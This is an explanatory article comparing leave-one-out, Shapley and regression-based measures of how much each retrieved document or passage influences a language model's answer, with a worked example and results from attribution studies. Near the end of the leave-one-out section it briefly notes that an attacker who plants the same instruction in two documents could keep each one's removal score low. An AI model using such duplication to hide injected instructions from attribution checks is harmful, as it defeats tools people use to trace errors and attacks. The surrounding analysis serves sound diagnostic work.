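# Leave-one-out, Shapley and conditional measures of each input's influence on a language model's output

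## What it means for one input to influence an answer

Context attribution measures how much each part of a language model's prompt contributed to the text the model produced. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When people use a model to answer questions, the prompt often contains more than the question. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches documents that look relevant, a program places them in the prompt, and the model answers using the whole prompt. To check a claim, a reader may want to know which documents influenced the answer, and a developer may want to find the passage that caused an error. In *MaxShapley*, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) want search companies to be able to pay publishers according to what each page contributed.

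Overlap between inputs makes the influence of any one of them hard to define. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that treating documents retrieved for the same query as independent is unrealistic, because they tend to repeat one another. If two documents state the same fact, deleting only one of them may change almost nothing, even though the answer depends entirely on that fact.

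The ideas behind these methods predate current language models. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words from the input of neural text classifiers and recorded how the log-likelihood of the correct label changed. They also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal flips a decision. The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by Lloyd Shapley on how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, credit the more recent name "context attribution" to *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024).

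In an invented example, someone asks a language model when the Harlow Bridge opened and who designed it, and a search returns five documents. A is an encyclopedia entry that gives the opening year as 1932. B is a newspaper article that gives the same year. C names the designer, Ruth Alder. D describes a different bridge. E is a local history that dates the bridge only to the early 1930s. The model answers that the bridge opened in 1932 and that Ruth Alder designed it.

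### Scoring a fixed response

A *source* is one unit of the input that receives a score. Here the sources are documents, but they could be paragraphs, sentences or single words. The *response* is the output being explained. An *ablation* is one run of the model with some of the sources removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text of those sources, but there are other ways to remove it, and the choice affects the scores. A *value function*, written v(S), gives each ablation a number that measures how strongly the model supports the response when only the sources in the subset S are present.

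Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use a value function that is close to standard. For a question Q and a response made of tokens r₁ to r_T,

v(S) = log P(r₁ | Q, S) + log P(r₂ | r₁, Q, S) + … + log P(r_T | r₁, …, r_T₋₁, Q, S).

In practice, the model generates the response once, with all the sources in place. A program then removes some sources, gives the model the question, the remaining sources and the original response, and records the probability the model assigns to each token of that response. Each probability is conditioned on the preceding tokens of the original response, even where the model would now have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. The logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole response. Each such evaluation is a *model call*, the usual unit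 for measuring how much computation these methods need.

Differences in v are easier to interpret than its absolute level. With natural logarithms, a fall of 1 means the response has become about 2.7 times less probable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a threshold of a factor of two, or a change of about 0.7 in v, when they counted the sources relevant to a statement.

Definitions of v vary a little. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) averages over the tokens instead of summing, and Patel and colleagues subtract the value of the empty context so that v starts from zero. Neither change affects how the sources of one response compare, because averaging divides every value by the same length, and a constant cancels when one value is subtracted from another. The choice of which tokens to score has more effect. A user who cares only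 about the opening year can score the tokens of that statement alone, with the earlier part of the response supplied. Otherwise, the one token that carries the year is scored together with a dozen or more that hardly depend on the documents.

Patel and colleagues describe an alternative to scoring the old response, in which the model writes a new answer from each subset of the sources and a second model grades it. This is a sensible way to find out how good the answer would have been without a document. It is less suited to explaining the original answer, because a new answer can differ for reasons that have little to do with the missing source.

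In *RepoShapley*, Huo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on code completion, where the sources are snippets from other files in a project. They computed Shapley values from three value functions: the log-likelihood of the correct completion, whether a newly generated completion matched it exactly, and how closely the new completion resembled it. They then used each set of scores to train a model to filter its own context, and the log-likelihood scores produced the best filter. They explain that a snippet may supply the right variable type without making the whole completion correct, which raises the log-likelihood but not the exact-match score. They add that generation is sensitive to small changes in the context, which can alter the completion from the first few tokens onward. The result favours scoring a fixed text, but it supports scoring the model's own response only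 by extension, because the fixed text in this experiment was the reference completion from the project.

New answers may also word the same claim differently, so the claim has to be found again. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), a study of whether models cite passages they did not use, picks the sentence in the new answer that shares the most words with the original claim, with a minimum overlap of 0.3, and then checks what that sentence cites.

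Holding the response fixed has two drawbacks. First, it requires token probabilities, which many commercial services do not return. For models that return only text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead generate a new output and measure its similarity to the original. They found that some similarity measures gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities. Second, v(S) measures support for the exact words of the response. If the model copied a phrase from document A, deleting A can lower v even though B still supplies the year.

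### Necessity, dependence and origin

"Did document A influence the answer?" can mean at least three things, which *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. The first is whether A is necessary, that is, whether the answer changes when A alone is removed. The second is whether the answer depends on the fact, wherever it appears, that is, whether the answer changes when every source that states the fact is removed. The third is which source the model read, A or B.

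Deleting A can show whether A is necessary for the answer. Deleting every copy of the fact can show whether the answer depends on it, but someone must first find all the copies, which are common enough in long documents that Yuan and colleagues devoted an audit to them. Deletion can't show which source the model used. Suppose the model still gives the year when either A or B is deleted, but not when both are. It may have taken the year from A and used B only when A was missing, taken it from B, or combined the two. Further deletions of A or B can't distinguish these possibilities.

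If the answer stays the same without A, then A was unnecessary, but the model may still have depended on the documents, and a citation of A may still be correct. The usual mistake is to treat a result about necessity as a result about dependence.

What a model learned in training also influences its answer, and deleting text from the prompt doesn't remove that influence. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) give the example of a programming manual that correctly says a function works in an older version of a software library. If the model learned this in training, deleting the passage barely changes the response, so the passage scores near zero even though a reader would need it to verify the answer. They also compared the rankings that four attribution methods gave before and after fine-tuning a model on related material. For Llama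 3 8B, the overlap between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 means identical.

Trinh and colleagues count this as a failure because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score regardless of what the model knows. Whether it is a failure depends on what the score is for. They distinguish the contribution of a *text* from the contribution of the *knowledge* it carries, and a removal score measures the text's contribution. Once the model knows the fact, the text is less necessary, so a lower score is accurate. (Fine-tuning also changes a model in other ways, so memory probably does not account for all of the reshuffling.) In practice, a low score does not show whether the source was irrelevant, had a copy elsewhere in the prompt, or contained something the model already knew.

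*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tests where a claim came from by changing the fact instead of deleting it. In the bridge case, this would mean replacing 1932 with a false year, say 1957, in all the documents and asking again. If the model now answers 1957, it took the year from the documents; if it still answers 1932, it relied on memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could decide came from memory.

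Abbas and colleagues then tested whether deletion could have told the two groups apart. They measured how often a detector ranks a claim from memory above a claim from the documents, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out scores, which come from deleting one passage at a time, reached only 0.54 to 0.67, probably because deleting a passage removes support for every candidate year at once, whereas substitution forces a choice between two of them.

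Substitution is also an imperfect test of where a claim came from. A model may read a passage and still reject an implausible date in it. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models tested, the share of claims assigned to memory rose from 4.6% to 16.3% as the false dates moved from a few years off to more than a century off. The edit also changes every passage, so it can distinguish the documents from memory but not A from B. Changing the year in A alone would create a conflict with B that the original prompt did not contain, and how the model resolves that conflict may not match how it handled the original prompt.

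Citations raise the same issue. Abbas and colleagues, who take the terms from earlier work, call a citation *correct* if the passage supports the claim, and *faithful* if the passage also had a causal influence on the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that caused the model to make it. When a model misreads a document, for example, one passage causes the resulting error even though nothing in the prompt supports it. Leave-one-out and Shapley scores are measures of contributive attribution.

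### Necessary, sufficient and merely correlated sources

A group of sources is *necessary* to the extent that the response loses support without it, and *sufficient* to the extent that the group supports the response by itself. *SelfCite* (2025), a method for training models to cite better, turns both into differences of log-probability. For a group G, in the notation used here,

necessity = v(all sources) − v(all sources except G)

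sufficiency = v(G) − v(all sources).

A large necessity means that the rest of the prompt cannot make up for the loss of G. A sufficiency near zero or above means that G alone does as well as the full prompt.

A source can have either property without the other. For the opening year, A is sufficient but unnecessary, because B contains the same fact. For the full response, C is necessary but insufficient, because only C names the designer, and it does not give the year. Trinh and colleagues require a method to find sources that score well on both properties, and they combine the two measures with a geometric mean, so a very low result on either sharply lowers the combined score. This is reasonable when each fact appears in only one source. When several sources state the same fact, it penalises a method for choosing A, even though A is a good source.

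C is also *essential*, meaning that it supplies something the response needs and no other source provides. E, a local history that places the bridge in the early 1930s, is only *correlated* with the key fact. On its own, it makes "1932" more probable by narrowing the guess to a few years, but it adds nothing when A or B is present. Any method that tests sources in isolation will give E some credit, while a method that tests E only alongside the others will give it none. Which result is right depends on whether the user wants to know what E could contribute or what it did contribute in this prompt.

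### The bridge example in numbers

Exact values let us compare the methods by hand. We measure v(S) from the empty context, so it is 0 when no documents are present. The opening year contributes 6 if S contains A or B, 2 if S contains E but neither A nor B, and 0 otherwise. C adds 4 whenever it is in S, and D never changes the value.

| Sources present | Opening year | Designer | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
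| none, or D alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A and B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| A and E | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C and E | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A and C | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| all five | 6 | 4 | 10 |

In log-probability terms, a value of 6 means that the response is about 400 times as probable as it would be with no documents. Adding the two columns is natural because the log-probability of the response is a sum over its tokens, some of which carry the year and others the name. Taking the maximum within a column accounts for redundancy, since once one document has stated the year outright, a second statement or a hint adds nothing to the value.

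Patel and colleagues build their method on a value function of the same form. They split an answer into key points, have a language model rate how well each source supports each point, and give every subset of sources the highest rating among its members on each point. Real models don't follow this rule exactly. Two documents that agree may influence a model slightly more than one does, and the order of the documents may matter. The rule also can't represent sources that are useful only in combination, such as the interface declaration and its implementation that Huo and colleagues mention, where each snippet of code looks uninformative without the other.

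## Removing one source at a time

The simplest way to score a source is to delete it, keep everything else in place, and record how much support the response loses. For a source i in the full set of sources N,

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

This is the leave-one-out score, which equals the necessity of a group containing only that source. Scores can be negative, because a source that contradicts the response lowers v. Scoring n sources takes n + 1 model calls, one for the full prompt and one for each deletion, though some approximations take less compute.

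In the bridge example, v(N) is 10. If we delete A, B still supplies the year and the value stays at 10, so A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. E scores 0 because a hint about the decade adds nothing to an exact year, and D scores 0 because it describes another bridge. Deleting C removes the designer's name and lowers the value to 6, so C scores 4. The five scores add up to 4, although the documents together raised the value by 10. The scores leave out the other 6 units, which are everything the documents contributed to the opening year.

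The scores change when the prompt changes, even for documents whose text stays the same:

| Prompt | v | A | B | C | D | E | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all five documents | 10 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| without B | 10 | 4 | – | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| without B and E | 10 | 6 | – | 4 | 0 | – | 10 |
| without A and B | 6 | – | – | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Removing B raises A's score from 0 to 4. The score doesn't reach 6 because E still narrows down the year when A is missing. Removing E as well raises A's score to 6, and the scores add up to the total only when B and E are both gone.

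A source with a score of zero was therefore unnecessary, but the model may still have used it. In the full prompt, A and D have the same score, though A contains the answer and D is irrelevant. Leave-one-out scores would be a poor basis for paying publishers, since B's publisher could reduce A's score to zero by reprinting the year.

When sources work only in combination, the sum of their scores can instead exceed their joint effect. Suppose the designer's name gained 4 units only when C and a sixth document were both present. Deleting either one would lose all 4 units, so each would score 4, and their scores would add up to 8, twice their joint effect.

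The same problem arises outside document attribution. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies leave-one-out to teams of language-model agents. In one case where the agents divided up the work, a reference method gave three roles scores of 3, 11 and 0, while leave-one-out gave them 0, 8 and 0. The leave-one-out scores fall further when every agent has an identical clone, because the clone can always do the removed agent's work. Trinh and colleagues found that what the model learned in training can also substitute for a removed source.

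### How often documents repeat a fact

How much this matters in practice depends on how often a prompt contains the same fact twice. In October 2026, Yuan and colleagues published an audit of two benchmarks of questions about long documents containing text, tables and charts. The questions in MMLongBench-Doc are about whole PDFs, whose median length was 28 pages for the questions they examined. In MMDocRAG, each question comes with 15 candidate passages and images. Both benchmarks mark where the evidence is, and the marked places are called the *gold* evidence.

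Yuan and colleagues split each answer into the facts it requires, such as the numerator and denominator for a question about a ratio. They define a copy as a region outside the gold evidence that establishes one of these facts by itself. A *strict* copy gives the same value for the same entity, as "92%" and "fully 92%" do. A *loose* copy supports the same conclusion less precisely, as "about a third" does for 33%. Regions that establish a fact only when read together don't count as copies, and neither does a pointer such as "see page 16". By these definitions, B is a strict copy of A, and E is at most a loose one.

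Claude, a language model, annotated the documents under a written protocol, searching each one for the relevant words and numbers and reading the surrounding text. Two human reviewers then re-annotated 30 questions from each benchmark without seeing Claude's labels. They agreed closely with each other (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). They confirmed a strict copy in all 15 of the MMLongBench-Doc questions where Claude had reported one, and in 13 of 15 for MMDocRAG. Claude's errors were mostly missed copies. In each benchmark, both reviewers found copies in 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had labelled copy-free.

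In the MMLongBench-Doc test sample, 30 of the 154 questions to which the definitions applied (19.5%) had a strict copy outside the gold evidence. This is probably an underestimate. If Claude missed copies in 2 of every 15 of the remaining questions, the true rate is about 30%. That correction is rough because the miss rate comes from only 15 questions. The 95% interval for the miss rate is 4% to 38%, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 50%. An earlier sample of 60 questions, which Yuan and colleagues used to develop the protocol, had a rate of 43%, and they could not fully explain the difference.

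Copies are at least as common among retrieved passages. In 28% of the MMDocRAG questions, a candidate outside the gold evidence supplied a required fact by itself. In 52%, at least two candidates supported the same fact, counting gold passages that repeat one another. Such overlap is to be expected when a search system selects passages for their relevance to a single question. Copies appeared in 54% of questions about financial reports, but in only 4% of those about tutorial slides. More than half of the redundant test questions had a copy in a different form from the original, usually a sentence that restates a value from a chart.

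These copies also distort other kinds of evaluation. When a search tool returns a page with a copy, the benchmark counts this as a miss. For the 46 questions with a strict copy on another page, this lowered the measured success rate of four search tools by 13 to 24 percentage points. In MMDocRAG, 11.4% of the citations marked wrong pointed to strict copies. Giving credit for equivalent evidence reversed 11% of the pairwise rankings among the 65 stronger systems, though GPT-4.1 stayed first. The original scoring favoured systems that cite every copy over those that cite one sufficient passage.

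### Masking one copy and masking all of them

Yuan and colleagues then tested how copies affect removal. They assembled 56 facts with a copy on another page and 98 controls, whose key words or numbers appeared only in the gold region. Each input had six pages, including the gold page, any page with a copy, and some distractors. They asked each question with no mask, with the gold region masked, and with every known instance of the fact masked. Three of the four models read images of the pages, with grey boxes over the masked regions. The fourth read text, with a placeholder in place of the masked lines. An answer *survives* a mask if it was correct without the mask and stays correct with it.

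| Model | Correct answers with a copy present | Survive masking the gold region | Survive masking every instance | Survive the first mask but fail the second | Controls that survive masking the gold region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 55% | 16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 46% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 41% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 56% | 11% |

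When the document contained another copy of the fact, 76% to 94% of correct answers stayed correct after the gold region was masked, but only 20% to 53% did after every instance was masked. So for 41% to 56% of the answers, masking a single region would suggest that the region was unnecessary, even though the answer depended on the fact it contained. Random masks of the same area changed only 4% to 10% of answers, so damage to the page can't explain the effect.

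The samples contain only 25 to 32 correct answers per model, so the intervals are wide. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the 95% interval around 55% is 37% to 75%, but the lower bound is above 22% for every model. The researchers also selected these facts for the experiment, so the percentages describe what happens when a copy is present, not what happens on a typical question. On the 81 inputs from the test sample, the effect was about the same size, at 40% to 55%, but that estimate uses only 10 to 14 correct answers per model.

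Two of the four models failed a validity check. Before the experiment, Yuan and colleagues decided that at most 20% of the controls should survive masking of the gold region, excluding controls that the model could answer without the document. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the text model passed, with 14.0% and 11.6%. InternVL3-8B narrowly failed with 20.4%, and GPT-6.1 Sol failed with 28.4%. The researchers read the surviving cases and found that the fact was still available, for example in a picture or elsewhere in the text, in 8 of InternVL3-8B's 11 cases and 14 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 19. In the other five GPT-6.1 Sol cases, the model seems to have remembered the public document.

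This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the search for controls failed more than the masking did. But it was made after the fact, and under the researchers' own rule the masking test is not validated for those two models. The main finding doesn't depend on them, since the two models that passed showed the largest effects.

In the experiment, the models answered again after each mask, and a program marked the new answers right or wrong. A leave-one-out score instead uses log-probability, which can fall when a source is removed even if the answer stays correct. A duplicated source might therefore get a small positive score in practice, whereas it gets exactly zero in the bridge example.

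Results from plain text support the same conclusion. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers built from language models, which assign a probability to each answer in a fixed set. Across 3,279 questions, it deleted each unit of the document in turn, such as a sentence or table row, and checked whether the unit with the highest leave-one-out score was one that human annotators had marked as evidence. With Gemma-4-31B-it, this was true in 63% of cases.

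They compared leave-one-out with their own method, which learns to predict leave-one-out scores from the model's attention weights. On questions where deleting one marked unit lowered the probability of the answer by at least 0.05, leave-one-out scored 1.2 points below their method on one model and 4.6 points below it on another. On the other questions, it was 20 to 30 points behind on the first model and 34 to 42 points behind on the second. For some of these questions, the probability fell only when all the marked units were deleted together. For others, unmarked text contained the same evidence, or the model could answer without the document.

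The good result in the first group was nearly guaranteed, because the group consists of questions where a single deletion has an effect. The comparison also uses human judgements of which text supports the answer, so a low score for a redundant sentence counts as an error even when the model could do without that sentence. The study is good evidence that leave-one-out is unreliable for finding supporting passages, but weaker evidence about whether the scores measure necessity correctly.

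Some systems treat an unchanged answer as a sign that the evidence went unused. EVICT, for example, masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if it stays the same. Yuan and colleagues calculated that if Qwen2.5-VL-7B always cited the gold region, EVICT would withhold 86% of its correct answers to questions with a copy, against 16% for the controls. This is weak evidence of how EVICT performs in actual use, because only 18% of the regions that the model cited in a usable format overlapped the evidence.

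The same mistake can affect benchmarks. DocAttriBench identifies the evidence on a page by masking one region at a time, and it excludes ambiguous cases. Among the questions that Yuan and colleagues could check, the benchmark had kept 68% of those without copies but only 37% of those with them. They did not have the filtering logs, so they could not establish that the filter caused this difference. If it did, the benchmark contains too few of the questions on which masking a single region is least reliable.

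### Removing copies together

The obvious remedy is to delete all the copies at once and measure how necessary the group is. Removing A and B together lowers the value from 10 to 6, a loss of 4, although each scores 0 when removed alone. Removing A, B and E lowers it by 6, the whole contribution to the opening year. The loss of 4 measures how much the response depends on documents that state the year outright, while the loss of 6 also includes the document that only hints at it. The analyst has to decide which documents belong in the group, and the group's score doesn't show how to divide the credit among them.

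Testing every possible group quickly becomes impractical, since five documents form 31 groups and twenty form more than a million. Finding the copies first is more practical, and Yuan and colleagues built an automatic procedure to do this. A model that can read images writes down the fact that the region under test provides, along with the key numbers and names as they appear on the page. A program searches the rest of the document for blocks of text that contain those strings or otherwise look relevant. The model then checks whether each block alone establishes the same fact with the same value, and the program masks the original region and every block that passed.

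For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, survival was 86.2% with only the gold region masked, 37.9% with the automatic set masked, and 24.1% with every block containing an annotated copy masked. The automatic set therefore closed 78% of the gap between the other two conditions. The share was almost the same for InternVL3-8B and the text model, though with intervals from about 50% to 100% or more. Masking the same amount of unrelated text changed survival by less than 5 points.

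Yuan and colleagues wanted the detector to find at least 70% of the pages with copies (a recall of 0.70) and to be correct about at least half of the pages it flagged (a precision of 0.50). It met the precision target with 0.50, but its recall was only 0.47. A reviewer then looked at 28 apparent false alarms and found that ten were real copies missing from the annotation, which raised recall to 0.55 and precision to 0.68. The masking worked better than you would expect from these figures because it only had to remove copies from a six-page input. The detector found a copy for 21 of the 29 facts that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had answered correctly. The copies it missed would probably do more harm in a prompt that contained the whole document.

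A cruder method masks every block that contains one of the key strings, without checking whether the block states the same fact. This reduced survival further, to between 8% and 21%, but only because it masked three times as much area. Only 27% of the extra blocks were copies, against 61% for the verified set. The cruder method also changed whether the answer was correct for 9.5% of the controls, compared with 3.3%. Deleting enough of any prompt will destroy the answer, so a low survival rate shows dependence on a particular fact only if the mask leaves the rest of the prompt intact.

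Group removal is sometimes a good shortcut even without a search for copies. On questions from the HotpotQA dataset, Liu and colleagues found that the effect of deleting a whole paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' leave-one-out scores. That suggests there was little duplication within the paragraphs. The finding doesn't extend to A and B, which are separate documents. Each has a leave-one-out score of zero, but removing both causes a drop of 4.

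ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, instead removes a random subset of the sources in each run and records the probability of the original response. It then fits a linear model that predicts this probability (on a logit scale) from which sources were present, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Each source's score is its weight in this model. A gets some credit because B is missing from about half of the runs, and in those runs A affects the response's probability.

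Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite with their text model on the same six-page inputs, using 128 random deletions for each. When the fact had a copy, the gold block's score was about a third of its score in the controls, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. All the copies together scored about as much as a single gold block in the controls. ContextCite had divided the credit among them, which avoids the zeros but can make each copy look unimportant next to a source that has no copy. Shapley values share credit in a similar way. The rankings varied noticeably with the number of deletions, so the averages are more trustworthy than the scores for any one question.

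### What leave-one-out answers well

Leave-one-out is the right measure for deciding whether you can drop one source and keep the rest. If source A scores zero, deleting it doesn't reduce support for the response. This requires no assumption about how to share credit among sources, because the score directly measures the effect of that deletion. Conditional mutual information, its counterpart in information theory, likewise measures what one variable adds when the others are known.

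Dropping several sources at once because each scored zero is a mistake. In the bridge example, deleting A, B, D and E together would leave only the designer's name, with a value of 4. It is safer to delete one source at a time and score the rest again after each deletion. If B is deleted first, A's score rises to 4, so A stays. D and E still score zero and can be deleted one after the other, which leaves A and C with the full value of 10. If A were deleted first, the procedure would keep B instead, so the remaining documents are sufficient but not necessarily better than the ones removed.

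Leave-one-out also finds the single source whose removal lowers the value most, and by definition no other method can do this better. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make this point about one of their own tests, which removes the k highest-scoring sources and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls. The guarantee holds only for k = 1. In the bridge example, the set of three documents whose removal lowers the value most is A, B and C, which takes it from 10 to 2. Leave-one-out ranks C first but gives the other four documents a score of zero, so it can't distinguish A and B from the irrelevant D.

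A high score is therefore more informative than a low one. If deleting one passage makes the response far less probable, a developer looking for the cause of an error has good reason to check that passage first. A single planted instruction that changes the model's answer should get a high score. An attacker who puts the same instruction in two documents could keep both scores low, since deleting either one would leave the other in place.

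## Averaging over all subsets with Shapley values

Leave-one-out gives A and B each a score of zero because it tests each one only when the other is present. The Shapley value tests each source with every subset of the other sources. Suppose we add the sources to an empty context one at a time. A source's marginal contribution is the change in v when we add it to the sources already there. Its Shapley value is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders.

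For the opening year only A, B and E matter, and they can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | E adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| A, E, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, E | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B, E, A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| E, A, B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| E, B, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 8/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 |

C adds 4 whenever it joins, and D never adds anything. The Shapley values are therefore 8/3 (about 2.67) each for A and B, 4 for C, 0 for D and 2/3 for E. They sum to 10, the full value of the five documents.

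For n sources, the ordering form of the definition is

φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of v(P and i) − v(P),

where P is the set of sources that come before i in that order. Many orders put the same set before i, so grouping them gives the subset form:

φ(i) = the sum, over every subset S without i, of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With five documents, it is 1/5 for the empty set, 1/20 for each set of one, 1/30 for each set of two, 1/20 for each set of three and 1/5 for the set of all four others. Each subset size therefore has a total weight of 1/5. The term for the set of all four others is the leave-one-out score, whose weight would fall to 1/10 with ten documents.

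The orders are used only for averaging. When a program evaluates v(S), it normally keeps the documents in S in their original sequence in the prompt. Five documents have 32 subsets and ten have 1,024, which is why *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* calls the exact calculation feasible only for small numbers of documents. Sampling and regression can estimate the values from fewer runs.

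### The four axioms

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule for dividing v among the sources that meets four conditions. *Efficiency* requires the scores to add up to the total value, measured from the empty context. *Symmetry* requires equal scores for two sources that make the same marginal contribution to every subset of the others. The *dummy* condition requires a score of zero for a source that never changes the value, such as D. *Additivity* requires a source's score under the sum of two value functions to equal the sum of its scores under each. Leave-one-out meets all of these conditions except efficiency, because its scores in the example add up to 4 instead of 10.

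Because Shapley values are additive, we could work out the opening year and the designer separately and then add the results. Log-probabilities add up over tokens, so a program can also compute Shapley values for each token or statement and sum them to get the values for the whole response.

This axiom is about adding value functions, not groups of sources, and the Shapley formula satisfies it whatever v looks like. Nematov and colleagues write that the axioms generally fail for retrieved documents because the log-likelihood is "non-additive", meaning that two separate groups of documents together need not be worth the sum of what each is worth alone. A and B are an example, with a joint value of 6 instead of 12, but this does not violate the axiom. If v were additive in their sense, each source would contribute the same amount to every subset, so its leave-one-out score would equal its Shapley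 value and there would be no reason to average.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Shapley Context Pruning* that the value function they train does not strictly satisfy all the axioms. The axioms are conditions on how to divide the value, so a trained value function can't violate them. It can model the documents' contributions poorly, but that is a separate problem that the axioms do not prevent.

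### How copies share credit

You can get the scores for the opening year more quickly by splitting its 6 units into two layers. Any one of A, B and E could supply the first 2 units, so they share that layer equally and get 2/3 each. Only A or B could supply the other 4, so they get 2 more each. This works because whichever member of a group joins first gets the whole layer, and each member is equally likely to be first.

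The same argument gives the scores for any number of documents that state the year outright:

| Documents stating the year | Score of each | Their combined score | Score of E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 5.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 5.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 5.82 | 0.18 |

Unlike leave-one-out, Shapley values give copies of a source some credit, but each copy's score falls as more are added. With ten copies, each scores 0.58 while C still scores 4, even though the year accounts for more of the response's value than the designer does. A low Shapley value can therefore mean that a source matters little or that many other sources contain the same information.

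E gets a positive score although it adds nothing to the actual prompt. All its credit comes from orders in which it joins before both A and B, so the score reflects what E could contribute if neither A nor B were present.

The sharing also matters when shortening a prompt. Chen and colleagues rank sentences by estimated Shapley value and discard the lowest before a language model reads the text. In their analysis, leave-one-out gave duplicated sentences scores near zero, and they chose Shapley values partly to avoid this. The ranking keeps a duplicated fact from disappearing entirely, but it doesn't remove the duplication. Keeping the top three documents in the bridge example would retain A, B and C, although A and C alone have the full value of 10.

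### Finding the most damaging documents to remove

Nematov and colleagues compared exact Shapley values with leave-one-out on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a general-knowledge dataset, and 100 from BioASQ, a biomedical one. Each question came with ten documents, of which five were relevant, four were on the same topic but did not help to answer it, and one was irrelevant. Three small open models answered the questions.

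For each question, they searched exhaustively for the k documents whose joint removal lowered the value most. They then checked what share of a method's k highest-scoring documents belonged to that set. Choosing at random would score 0.20 for k = 2 and 0.50 for k = 5.

| Dataset and model | Shapley, k = 2 | Leave-one-out, k = 2 | Shapley, k = 5 | Leave-one-out, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Qwen 3B | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
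| Natural Questions, Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 8B | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| BioASQ, Qwen 3B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| BioASQ, Mistral 7B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| BioASQ, Llama 8B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Shapley values did better than leave-one-out in every case. The gap was largest for Mistral on Natural Questions at k = 2, where Shapley values scored 0.80 and leave-one-out scored 0.57, and much smaller on BioASQ at the same k. At k = 5 on Natural Questions, leave-one-out was only about 0.1 above chance. Overlap among the five relevant documents per question is a likely reason, though the researchers did not measure how often the documents repeated one another.

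Even exact Shapley values, which have no estimation error, missed about a fifth or more of the right documents. In the bridge example without E, C scores 4 and A and B score 3 each, so the two highest-scoring documents are C and either A or B. Removing that pair lowers the value by 4, because the remaining copy still supplies the year. Removing A and B together lowers it by 6. One score per source can't show that the effect of removing A depends on whether B is also removed.

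Exact Shapley values were not always the best. ContextCite's linear model matched them for Mistral at k = 2 on Natural Questions with 100 runs (0.80), and slightly beat them for Llama (0.82 against 0.79). Nematov and colleagues attribute the strong results of such linear models to the additivity axiom, but that can't be right, since the exact values satisfy it too. A simpler explanation is that no axiom concerns the removal of a set of k documents, so another way of weighting the subsets may work equally well for that task.

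### Duplicated, complementary and two-step evidence

Nematov and colleagues tested how the scores behave when the relation between documents is known. They wrote 20 questions for each of three relations, all about fictional places and people so that the models could not answer from memory. Each prompt had two useful documents followed by eight that did not help. They ran each question twice, swapping the two useful documents the second time, and had the model write a new response for each run.

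In the redundancy test, both useful documents contained the same answer. The researchers swapped their order, and whichever document came first consistently scored higher, so they concluded that the scores have a position bias.

Their printed example suggests another explanation. The question is about the traditional greeting in a place called Blimpton. One document describes "touching elbows while saying" a phrase, and the other an "elbow-touch greeting, accompanied by the standard phrase". In both orders, the model's answer copies the wording of the first document. The value function then measures support for those exact words, which the first document supplies and the second only paraphrases. The two documents state the same fact but make different marginal contributions, so symmetry doesn't require equal scores.

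Position still matters on this account, because it influences which wording the model copies. It is unclear whether position also influences the scores once the response exists, because the order and the response changed together in this experiment. Swapping the documents while keeping the old response would help to separate the two effects, since a preference for matching words would stay with the document that supplied them. Anyone who wants the two documents to count as equal could also score only the tokens that carry the fact, though the model may still favour a word it can copy.

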